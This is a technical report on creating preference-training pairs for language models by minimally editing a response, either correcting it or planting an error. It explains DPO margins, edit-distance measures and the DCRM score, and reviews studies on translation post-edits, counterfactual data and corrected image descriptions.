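# Improvement editing and adversarial editing: building preference pairs by changing a model's response

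## What an edited response is and how it becomes training data

Developers train large language models partly on preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label on the better one. Usually a model writes both responses and a human or machine judge picks the better one. In improvement editing and adversarial editing, someone instead creates the second response by changing an existing one as little as possible, either to improve it or to make it worse. The original and edited versions become the pair. Both methods change the text of a response, whereas "model editing" changes the weights of a network.

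### How a model learns from responses

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback for text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, expresses the probability of a whole response as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make some responses more probable and others less.

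Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest method, trains the model to reproduce given responses. The loss for one response is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, so lowering the loss raises the response's probability. SFT doesn't use rejected responses, so it gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

Preference training adds a contrast between a preferred response and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older method. After SFT, the model produces two responses to a prompt, and a labeller chooses the preferred response, $y_w$, over the rejected response, $y_l$. The developers then train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to score $y_w$ above $y_l$. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from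 the SFT model.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the practical motive: a reliable reward model is hard to train, and a poor one can spoil everything downstream. The DPO loss for a single pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

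Here $x$ is the prompt, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target model, which is being trained and has weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the target model from before preference training. $h(y)$ is the amount by which the log-probability of $y$ has risen since preference training began, and is negative if it has fallen. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the reinforcement-learning problem from which the formula is derived. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs.

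At the start of training the two models are identical, so $h$ is zero for both responses and the loss for a pair is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the loss falls to about 0.63. It falls to the same value if $y_w$ drops to a half of its old probability and $y_l$ to an eighth, because the loss depends only on the difference between $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$. This second outcome, in which the preferred response loses probability even as that difference grows, is called likelihood displacement, and near-identical pairs are especially prone to it.

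Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners collecting ordinary preference data want on-policy responses, because models differ in how they write. Strictly, on-policy responses are sampled from the target model itself, but in practice responses from a closely related model will often do. Lambert also points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative, so a labeller can rank two wrong answers.

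### One operation, two directions

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the creation of preference data into three stages: generating responses, judging them, and turning the judgements into pairs or another training signal. Editing merges the first two stages, because the editor decides before writing whether the edited response should be better or worse than the original.

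*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a reversal of cause and effect. In an ordinary comparison, two texts exist first and the preference follows. A translator who corrects a machine's output starts with one text and a preference for something better, then writes the second text to match that preference. The paper calls such preferences reliable "by construction", which slightly overstates the case, because an editor who misreads the source can introduce a new mistake, and the label then records only what the editor meant to do.

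An *improvement edit* fixes what is wrong with a response and keeps the rest, and the edited text becomes the preferred response in the pair. The person or model that makes this edit is the *reviser*. An *adversarial edit* makes a good response wrong or misleading while it still reads well, and the edited text becomes the rejected response.

Suppose the prompt is "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon, and who stayed in orbit?" and the target model answers "20 July 1969; Buzz Aldrin". The date is right, but Michael Collins stayed in orbit while Aldrin went down to the surface. A reviser replaces Aldrin's name with Collins's. Somebody else then changes the year in the corrected answer to 1968.

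| Edit | Preferred response ($y_w$) | Rejected response ($y_l$) |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 20 July 1969; Michael Collins (the edited text) | 20 July 1969; Buzz Aldrin (the model's answer) |
| Adversarial | 20 July 1969; Michael Collins (the mended answer) | 20 July 1968; Michael Collins (the edited text) |

The same answer wins both times. Neither pair ranks the Aldrin answer against the 1968 answer, which contain one falsehood each.

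The standard measure of an edit's size is *edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The first pair has a distance of two in words and twelve in characters, while the second has a distance of one in either unit, so a distance is hard to interpret without its unit. *Macro* (2026), which trains models to rewrite an input so that a prediction about it flips, divides the distance by the length of the original and subtracts the result from 1. In words, the Apollo edits would score 0.6 and 0.8. A rewrite longer than the original can score below zero.

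A *minimal edit* changes only what is needed to alter the quality or meaning in question. It differs slightly from a short edit because it is defined by its purpose. Replacing "Michael Collins" with "M. Collins" is a short edit, but it neither corrects an error nor introduces one, so it doesn't produce a preference pair.

Some methods produce a deliberately bad response without editing anything. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a model writes a modified instruction that is related to the original but different in meaning, then writes a good answer to the modified instruction. That answer serves as the rejected response to the original instruction. For the Apollo prompt, it might be a flawless account of Apollo 12. Lambert describes a similar method, which samples one poem with "start each sentence with the letter g" in the prompt and another without it, then pairs the two under the full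 prompt. Because both methods change the prompt, the two responses in a pair may have hardly a phrase in common. These methods are useful and related to adversarial editing, but they are not forms of it.

Papers use inconsistent terms for both kinds of edit. Improvement edits appear as revisions, corrections, refinements, post-edits and (in Fernandes and colleagues' survey) "post-editions". Adversarial edits appear as error injection, perturbation, corruption or negative augmentation. Other papers name the product instead of the act. *Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning With Preference Optimization For Visual Program Generation* (2025) uses "hard negative" for rejected programs produced by an editing algorithm, which are hard because they are close to the right answer. Some of these terms also cover things that are not edits. A "refinement" may be a complete rewrite, and a "hard negative" may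 be an ordinary sample that happens to be nearly right. This report uses "improvement edit" and "adversarial edit" for the operations, whatever a given paper calls them.

### Edits among the kinds of feedback

Fernandes and colleagues illustrate the options with a Portuguese sentence that means "The best food in the world is Portuguese" and a machine translation that reads "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". One annotator might give the translation a score of 0.7. Another might mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. A third might change "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is". A reader couldn't tell from the score alone that the translation reverses the meaning. The marks show where the errors are, and the edit also shows how to correct them.

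A comparison of two sampled translations would give the trainer even less information. The trainer would learn which one is better, but would have to work out why from the whole of both texts. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, classifies edits as "prescriptive" feedback, together with demonstrations, which are complete examples of the desired response. It classifies written comments as "descriptive" because somebody still has to act on them. The survey also notes that any edit can become an ordinary preference pair. DPO then receives two whole texts and a label, with no list of changes, so the location of the edit is preserved only because the rest of the two texts matches.

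The same survey offers some evidence that the extra information isn't worth having. It measured how much each signal helps recover the annotators' overall preference in HelpSteer3, a public dataset with preferences, scores and written comments. The binary choice alone supplied most of the information, and scores and comments added only a modest amount. But the test favours binary choices because its target was itself a preference, and according to the survey, locating an error in a chain of reasoning needs richer feedback than a binary choice.

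Edits also take more work to produce than choices. Lambert gives the usual intuition behind comparisons, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A reviser has to do some of the writing, though much less than someone who starts from scratch.

### Where the method came from

Translators were making improvement edits long before anyone trained on preference pairs. Post-editors correct raw machine translation before publication, and in 2006 Snover, Dorr and colleagues used such corrections to measure translation quality in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. Their Translation Edit Rate measures how much editing a system's output would need to match a reference translation exactly. In the human-targeted version, a person corrects the output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the measure counts the edits needed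 to get there, treating the move of a whole phrase as one edit. When post-edits were used as training data, the model usually learned to imitate the corrected text, and the raw translation was discarded. In 2024, Berger and colleagues kept both, with the post-edit as the preferred response and the raw translation as the rejected one. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, on 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian examples, though in more than half of the Russian examples the post-editor had changed nothing, so there was no real pair. On XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality score out of 100, the Russian translations rose from 65.1 before training to 93.6 after SFT on the post-edits, and to 94.8 after further training with a loss that combined SFT with a preference term. A preference loss without any SFT reached only 72.9. The preference term therefore helped, but most of the gain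 in Russian came from imitation, partly because the model often translated its instructions instead of the text before training. In German, the preference loss alone did about as well as SFT. Tower-Base had much more room to improve than GPT-OSS 120B, the far stronger model that Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) trained in *StalePO*. They paired post-edits of older systems' output with the raw translations, and plain DPO gave no measurable gain because, by their account, the model already translated better than most of the post-edits.

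The second ancestor edits inputs instead of outputs. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, suspected that classifiers of film reviews were relying on incidental features of the data, such as genre. They paid crowd workers to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and the reverse. The new label had to fit, the review had to stay coherent, and workers could not make unnecessary changes. Each revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. A small neural network trained only on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly, but only 55.7% of the revised ones. After training on both sets, it scored 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the revisions. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same kind of edit for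 testing. They asked the experts behind a dataset to make small changes to its test items that typically change the right answer. For example, the caption "two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs" is true of a picture of two chow dogs, but replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" makes it false. Across ten datasets, the models of the time did worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases.

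Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets from "adversarial examples", a useful distinction here because adversarial edits share the word "adversarial". An adversarial example changes an input so that the model's verdict changes but the true answer does not. An adversarial edit changes whether the response is true, so it is more like a contrast set.

The crowd workers' revisions also show that "minimal edit" is a loose idea in practice, since two careful editors with the same instructions mostly changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two people and compared which positions they had changed. The overlap was 25.5% on average and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

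Researchers soon disagreed about whether such data makes better classifiers. The combined training set held twice as many reviews as the original one, so some of the gain could have come from quantity. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested this on a task where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Edited examples improved results on data from other sources, but no more than a similar number of new, unedited examples did, and they sometimes made models less robust on especially difficult items. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to a lack of variety in the edits. Editors change sound features, but a model trained on their edits may fail to learn equally sound features that they left unchanged. Howard,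 Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, responded by allowing larger, more natural rewrites, which in some settings beat hand-made minimal edits on sentiment classification.

These experiments used classifiers, most of them small by today's standards, and changed the input. A preference pair instead keeps the prompt fixed and changes the response, but Joshi and He's worry still seems likely to apply. If a reviser corrects only dates and names, the resulting pairs contain no information about tone, relevance or logic, however precise each pair is.

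## Why two nearly identical responses can teach more precisely

Suppose the target model answers the Apollo prompt twice. One sample reads "20 July 1969; Michael Collins". The other is a cheerful paragraph that puts the astronaut before the date and names Buzz Aldrin. A judge prefers the first, which is shorter, drier, differently ordered and correct, but the trainer can't tell from the label which of these properties led to the preference. This is a credit-assignment problem, because the training algorithm has to spread one binary choice over every difference between the two texts. If the second answer were the first with only the name changed, only the name could explain the preference. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that responses with fewer differences give a clearer signal, because fewer of those differences are irrelevant to the preference.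 It also tried the idea with revisions written by a stronger model.

A simplified model in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows what happens to the irrelevant differences. It describes each response by a list of numerical features and assumes that training changes the response's log-probability by a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Let $v$ be the weights and $\delta$ the features of $y_w$ minus those of $y_l$. One step of DPO with step size $\eta$ then changes the weights by

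$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\, v^{\top}\delta)\;\delta$$

Everything in front of the final $\delta$ is a single positive number, so the weights move along the whole difference between the responses. Take two features, "names the right astronaut" and "cheerful tone", each 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the sampled pair, $\delta$ is (1, −1), so the step penalises cheerfulness as much as it rewards the right name. For the edited pair, $\delta$ is (1, 0), so the step rewards only the right name. A real network has no such tidy list of features, but training it on the sampled pair can also penalise cheerfulness unintentionally.

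Accidental differences do more harm when they are consistent across pairs, because those that vary in direction from pair to pair tend to average out. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs in which the preferred response always came from Gemma-2-9B-IT and the rejected one from a weaker Mistral model. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in the trained model's answers were emoji tokens, which were also more common in the preferred responses. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers with GPT-4's, the model's raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, though its length-corrected win rate rose slightly, from 12.6% to 13.3%. In a second trial, the preferred responses were human solutions to school mathematics problems and the rejected ones were the model's own. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began writing repetitive sentences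 with nonsensical calculations.

Pairs sampled from a single model also contain a lot of noise. Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini for the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Only 42% of those differences both concerned quality and favoured the preferred response.

Some methods limit how the two responses differ without editing either one. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs solutions that follow the same strategy, so that the label reflects how well each one carries it out. Minimal editing limits the difference further, because the two responses differ only where the edit was made.

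### The margin, token by token

The DPO loss makes the argument more exact. Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, $h(y)$ is a sum over them. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the margin $m$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss, as

$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_{t} a_t^w - \sum_{t} a_t^l\Big], \qquad a_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

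Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response, and $a_t$ is the change in that token's log-probability. The multiplier $\beta$ is the same for every token, whether the token is a year or a comma.

Before the first change, both responses have the same token in the same context at every position, so the two values of $a_t$ are equal and cancel, as do their gradients. After the change, the contexts differ, so the values may not cancel even where the tokens are identical. *TAB-PO* (2026) makes this point about structured output such as JSON, where both responses share punctuation and field names after the first difference.

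In the improvement pair from the Apollo example, the preferred response ends in "Michael Collins" and the rejected one in "Buzz Aldrin". Treat each word as a token and ignore punctuation and the end-of-response marker. "20", "July" and "1969" cancel, which leaves

$$m = \beta\,\big[a(\text{Michael}) + a(\text{Collins}) - a(\text{Buzz}) - a(\text{Aldrin})\big]$$

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token by exponentiating the token's score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. "Michael" and "Buzz" follow the same text, so this sum is the same for both and cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. At this position, the gradient therefore raises the score of "Michael", lowers the score of "Buzz" and doesn't directly change any other token's score. The surnames add little to the gradient if the model already gives them probabilities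 close to 1 after the first names.

The adversarial pair changes 1969 to 1968 and leaves the name unchanged. The last column of this table shows hypothetical changes in log-probability after a little training.

| Preferred | Rejected | Context | Invented changes | Contribution to $m/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | same | equal | 0 |
| July | July | same | equal | 0 |
| 1969 | 1968 | same | +0.5 and −0.7 | 1.2 |
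| Michael | Michael | different | +0.1 and −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Collins | Collins | different | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A fifth of the total comes from "Michael", a name that nobody edited. Training has made that name less likely after the wrong year, which doesn't help a model that never writes the wrong year.

This leftover may be small in practice, because a model often predicts the later words in much the same way after either version. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for the gradient to concentrate on the changed tokens. With $n$ unchanged tokens and $k$ changed ones, the condition is $n\varepsilon < \sqrt{k}\,c$, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the contribution of each unchanged token and $c$ is a lower bound for the changed ones. This is hard to satisfy in long responses. If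 one token in 401 is changed, $\varepsilon$ must be less than $c/400$. The gradient may still concentrate when the condition fails, but the proof does not cover that case.

The position of an edit therefore matters as well as its size. Changing a year in the last sentence leaves only a few tokens in the sum, while the same change in the first sentence leaves nearly the whole response. Two independently sampled responses often diverge within a few words, and every token after that stays in the sum. *TD-DPO* (2026) warns that DPO can then adjust the probabilities of irrelevant tokens and damage well-formed text. To avoid this, it combines pairs that differ in a few key tokens with a loss that weights changed and shared tokens differently. *GAW-PO* (2026) reviews this and other token-weighting schemes.

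Cancellation also has a drawback. *TAB-PO* points out that if the target model gives too little probability to a correct token that both responses share before the change, DPO cannot directly raise that probability. SFT on the preferred response would raise it.

### Measuring how close two responses are

Jaccard overlap is an alternative to edit distance that ignores order and compares the sets of tokens. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct tokens in the two responses, the overlap is

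$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

$J$ runs from 0, for no shared tokens, to 1, for identical sets. In the improvement pair, the responses share three of seven distinct words, so $J$ is 3/7. In the adversarial pair, they share four of six, so $J$ is 4/6. The table compares the correct answer, "20 July 1969; Michael Collins", with the other response in each pair and with a paraphrase, again counting words and ignoring punctuation.

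| Compared text | Edit distance | Jaccard overlap | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1969; Buzz Aldrin | 2 | 0.43 | No |
| 20 July 1968; Michael Collins | 1 | 0.67 | No |
| Apollo 11 touched down on the twentieth of July 1969, while Michael Collins remained in orbit | 12 | 0.24 | Yes |

Both measures put the only correct text furthest away because they count changes in wording. Changing one digit can make a true answer false, while a long paraphrase can leave every fact intact. Jaccard overlap also ignores word order, so "Collins stayed in orbit while Aldrin landed" and "Aldrin stayed in orbit while Collins landed" get the maximum overlap of 1, although the second is wrong about both men. Edit distance counts this swap as two substitutions. Neither measure accounts for where the first change falls, which determines how much of the margin cancels.

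### Closeness combined with a difference in quality

Huang and Goyal combine closeness and quality in a single score, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

$r_\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance in tokens. $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two whole responses. The numerator estimates how much useful difference a pair contains, and the denominator estimates the total difference, so a high DCRM means a large share of the difference is useful. If the reward model scores both responses equally, DCRM is zero however close they are.

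They compared three kinds of dataset, all built on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. In the first kind, one model writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. In the second, two different models write one response each, and the reward model chooses between them. The third uses the same responses as the second but always prefers the one from the stronger model. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 12.6% before training:

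| Responses and labels | Mean edit distance | Mean DCRM (× 100,000) | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from LLaMA-2 itself, reward model decides | 427 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Both from Gemma, reward model decides | 370 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Both from Mistral, reward model decides | 526 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| One from Gemma and one from Mistral, reward model decides | 542 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| The same pairs, Gemma always preferred | 542 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

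Ranking the rows by DCRM gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, but closeness explains only part of that order. The last two rows contain the same texts, so only the labels can explain the difference between them. The large jump in the first row coincides with a switch to on-policy responses. But for LLaMA-3.2-1B, Gemma's pairs worked better than the model's own (24.6% against 22.8%).

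Across a larger set of datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, which corresponds to about a third of the variation. Edit distance alone had a correlation of −0.51, and the reward gap alone 0.43. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations.

Huang and Goyal then used the score to choose pairs. Picking the pair with the highest DCRM from LLaMA-3.2's own samples, instead of the pair with the largest reward gap, raised the model's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. The same change made almost no difference for LLaMA-2. When they removed the reward gap from the formula and took the closest pairs, LLaMA-2's win rate was only 14.8%, against 22.4% with the full score. Two samples that happen to be close are often about equally good, so a model learns little from a label on them. An editor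 avoids this problem by changing the quality on purpose.

None of these datasets contained edited pairs. Huang and Goyal report average edit distances of about 200 to 540 tokens for their main datasets, so the results can't show whether a distance of two is better still. The benefit also levelled off at high DCRM values, which they suspect reflects the limits of the reward model. Those limits matter even more for edited pairs, because a good adversarial pair would get a DCRM of zero if the reward model failed to detect a changed digit.

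### Other things that make a pair valuable

In two 2025 studies, preference pairs with a substantial gap in quality worked better than pairs with a small one, which at first seems to be a reason against small edits. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, scored responses from 0 to 9 with a large judge model and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs with different score gaps. Gaps of 2 or 3 worked best, beating gaps of 1 by 1.3 points on average and gaps of 4 or more by 5.4. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt and chose pairs by their place in the distribution of rewards. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below gave a win rate of 48.2%. Using a rejected response one standard deviation above the mean instead cut this to 34.6%. The widest gap, between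 the best response and the worst, gave 43.1%.

Both studies measured gaps in score, not in wording. A single wrong digit can lower an answer's score by many points if the judge notices it. He and colleagues attribute the weakness of small gaps to noise, which makes sense when a judge gave one response an 8 and the other a 7 but could easily have reversed them. That explanation applies less to an edited pair, because the editor knows which fact changed and doesn't need the judge to rank the two versions. It still applies to edits so slight that nobody could say which version is better.

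A more serious difficulty is that the quality of the preferred response seems to matter more than the gap between the two responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the best available response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one. The AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the preferred one, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. In another test, they widened the quality gap without changing the preferred responses, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Similarly, in a study by He and colleagues, pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or more beat those where it scored 6 or less by 9.35 points.

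Minimal contrast therefore conflicts with high quality when the original answer is poor. If a reviser fixes only one of several faults, the preferred response is still mediocre. A complete rewrite would improve the text but make the comparison less precise. Adversarial edits can avoid this problem by starting from an excellent answer, but they change only the rejected response, which mattered less in Pan and colleagues' experiments. However, those experiments didn't plant single errors in good answers, and a broad chat benchmark could easily miss an improvement in something as narrow as getting dates right.

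Pan and colleagues also provide a theoretical objection, which turns out to be weaker than it looks. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses. If the two distributions are nearly the same, their ratio is close to 1 and DPO has little to learn. But similar texts don't imply similar distributions. If every preferred answer contains 1969 and every rejected one 1968, the distributions don't overlap at all, even though each pair differs by one character. The derivation also assumes that the two responses are independent draws, whereas an editor makes one from the other.

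They also found that if the preferred responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the target model, DPO is approximately SFT on the preferred responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their experiment on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8%. They are similar because the pushes away from a model's own samples average to zero over enough samples. These pushes also average to zero in the first training step when a reviser edits fresh on-policy responses, so on average that step has the same direction as SFT on the edited texts. Pairing makes the step more precise by reducing the noise around that average. SFT on one edited answer also reinforces every phrase that the model happened to sample, while in a pair the text before the edit is the same in both responses, so its effects cancel.

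The value of an edit also depends on the target model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated a pair's influence by checking how closely its gradient matched the average gradient on held-out pairs. Pairs with medium influence helped most. Low-influence pairs made the held-out loss worse, and high-influence pairs led to overfitting. The researchers then selected pairs using an approximation that needed less compute. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its own SFT version on AlpacaEval was 87.1% after training on the selected 64% of the data, compared with 78.4% after training on all of it. The selections overlapped more within a model family than between families, so a pair that is useful for one model may be useless or harmful for another. This suggests building edited pairs around errors that the target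 model makes.

He and colleagues found a particularly bad case of mismatch. When all the preferred responses came from other models and all the rejected ones came from the target model, the trained model averaged 15.9 over three benchmarks, below its average of 16.9 before preference training. A mixture in which both sources appeared on both sides gave an average of 29.4. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned superficial marks of its own style and suppressed them. A reviser who rewrites every answer from scratch would produce the same arrangement. A minimal edit keeps most of the target model's wording in the preferred response, which should leave fewer such marks for the model to learn, unless the reviser makes the same stylistic change every time.

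## Improvement edits made by annotators, experts and users

People edit a model's responses either because a developer pays them to or because they need the text themselves. Hired editors follow instructions, and the developer plans from the start to train on their edits. A user might fix a drafted email before sending it, and the developer only finds the edit in a log afterwards. Both kinds of editing yield preference pairs of the same form, but an edit from a log is harder to interpret because nobody told the user what to fix or asked them to read the whole response.

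### How hired editors make a pair

The editor sees a prompt, any accompanying image or source text, and one response from a model. They replace faulty passages until the response is good enough. The edited response becomes $y_w$ and the original becomes $y_l$. A response the editor leaves unchanged yields no pair, but it can still serve as an SFT example. The positions of the changes are also worth saving, because some training losses use them.

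Instructions differ mainly in how much the editor may change. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to correct the parts of an image description that did not match the picture, which leaves little room for personal taste. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, let professional writers rewrite any part of a paragraph and make as many edits as they liked, provided they labeled each edit with the type of fault it fixed. The writers also scored the paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, without knowing which model had written it.

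Skilled editing is expensive. The writers earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours, so each paragraph of about 200 words cost $4 and took about seven minutes. The $4 is six times what Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite a film review in 2019. Each paragraph received nearly eight edits, so each edit cost about 50 cents.

Editors also spend time on responses that turn out to need no change. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, work out which responses to send to an editor when checking is costly. They want to miss as few edits as possible while limiting both the total cost and the share of checks that end in no change. If all the probabilities were known, the best rule would send a response $z$ to the editor when

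$$\eta(z) > a + b\,c(z)$$

where $\eta(z)$ is the probability that the editor would change it, $c(z)$ is the cost of checking it, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the two limits. Suppose $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.02 per minute. A short answer that takes two minutes to check should then go to the editor if the chance of an edit is above 34%, but a proof that takes twenty minutes should go only if the chance is above 70%.

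In practice, nobody knows $\eta$, and the developer learns whether a response needed editing only after sending it to the editor. Mirrokni and colleagues' algorithm therefore updates its estimates as the editor's decisions arrive. On four benchmarks of reasoning and factual questions, it balanced cost, wasted checks and missed edits better than a language model that picked the batch directly. But the rule treats all edits as equally valuable, whether they correct a comma or a drug dose.

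### Corrections to image descriptions

In 2023, models that answered questions about images often described things that were not there. Yu and colleagues' human raters found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers from GPT-4V, the strongest such model they tested. Having annotators correct an answer avoids a problem with the usual remedy, which was to have them rank whole answers. Long descriptions tend to be right and wrong about different things, so annotators disagree about which is better.

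The annotators corrected about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a vision-language model built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected stretches of text. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions and 16.5% numbers.

Yu and colleagues then trained Muffin with a version of DPO that gives corrected tokens more weight, which they call dense direct preference optimization (DDPO). It replaces the log-probability of a response, wherever that appears in the DPO loss, with a weighted average:

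$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in U} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma |C|$$

$U$ and $C$ are the sets of unchanged and changed tokens, and $|U|$ and $|C|$ are their sizes. The weight $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and Yu and colleagues set it to 5. Dividing by $N$ stops longer responses from getting larger totals. If each word is one token and 8 words out of 64 are changed, they carry 12.5% of the weight in an ordinary average and 42% in this one.

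The weighting also reduces the contribution of unedited words that come after a change. In the Apollo pair with different years, setting $\gamma$ to 5 cuts the share of the margin due to "Michael" from 20% to about 5%. But text before the first change no longer cancels exactly unless $N$ is the same for both responses, so a correction that is longer or shorter than the error leaves a small remainder. Later losses weight changed tokens in other ways.

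Human raters checked each model's answers to 146 prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination of each type.

| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin as it was) | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| Fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Full method, but with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
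| Full method, with DDPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations, is the fall in the "Objects" column. The overall rate fell by about a quarter, and only half of that can be credited to the corrections. The other half came from another part of the method, fine-tuning on VQAv2, a public set of questions about images with short human answers. This fine-tuning had no effect on object hallucinations, so the corrections account for the entire improvement there.

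The evidence that the weighting itself helps is weak, because the gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is three answers out of 146, and plain DPO did better on numbers. Most of the benefit seems to come from having corrected pairs at all.

A model can also avoid hallucinations by saying less. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer as the trained model, and on LLaVA Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers, Muffin's score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 after training. But brevity can't explain the whole improvement, because objects that were not in the picture also fell as a proportion of all objects mentioned, from 24.5% to 7.5% on Object HalBench.

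With only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 human rankings from a separate project, LLaVA-RLHF. The two datasets also had different prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't prove that correction is ten times as efficient.

Another experiment shows why it can help to start from the model's own answer. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their trained model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V. It began to mention 1.8 times as many objects, and its overall hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly worse than before any training. By their account, the model had learned to give more detail than it could recognize in the images. A corrected answer stays close to the level of detail in the model's original answer. Corrections may also help the model that produced the original answers more than they help other models. When Yu and colleagues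 trained LLaVA on the corrections to Muffin's answers, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by only 5.9%.

### Editing prose without a right answer

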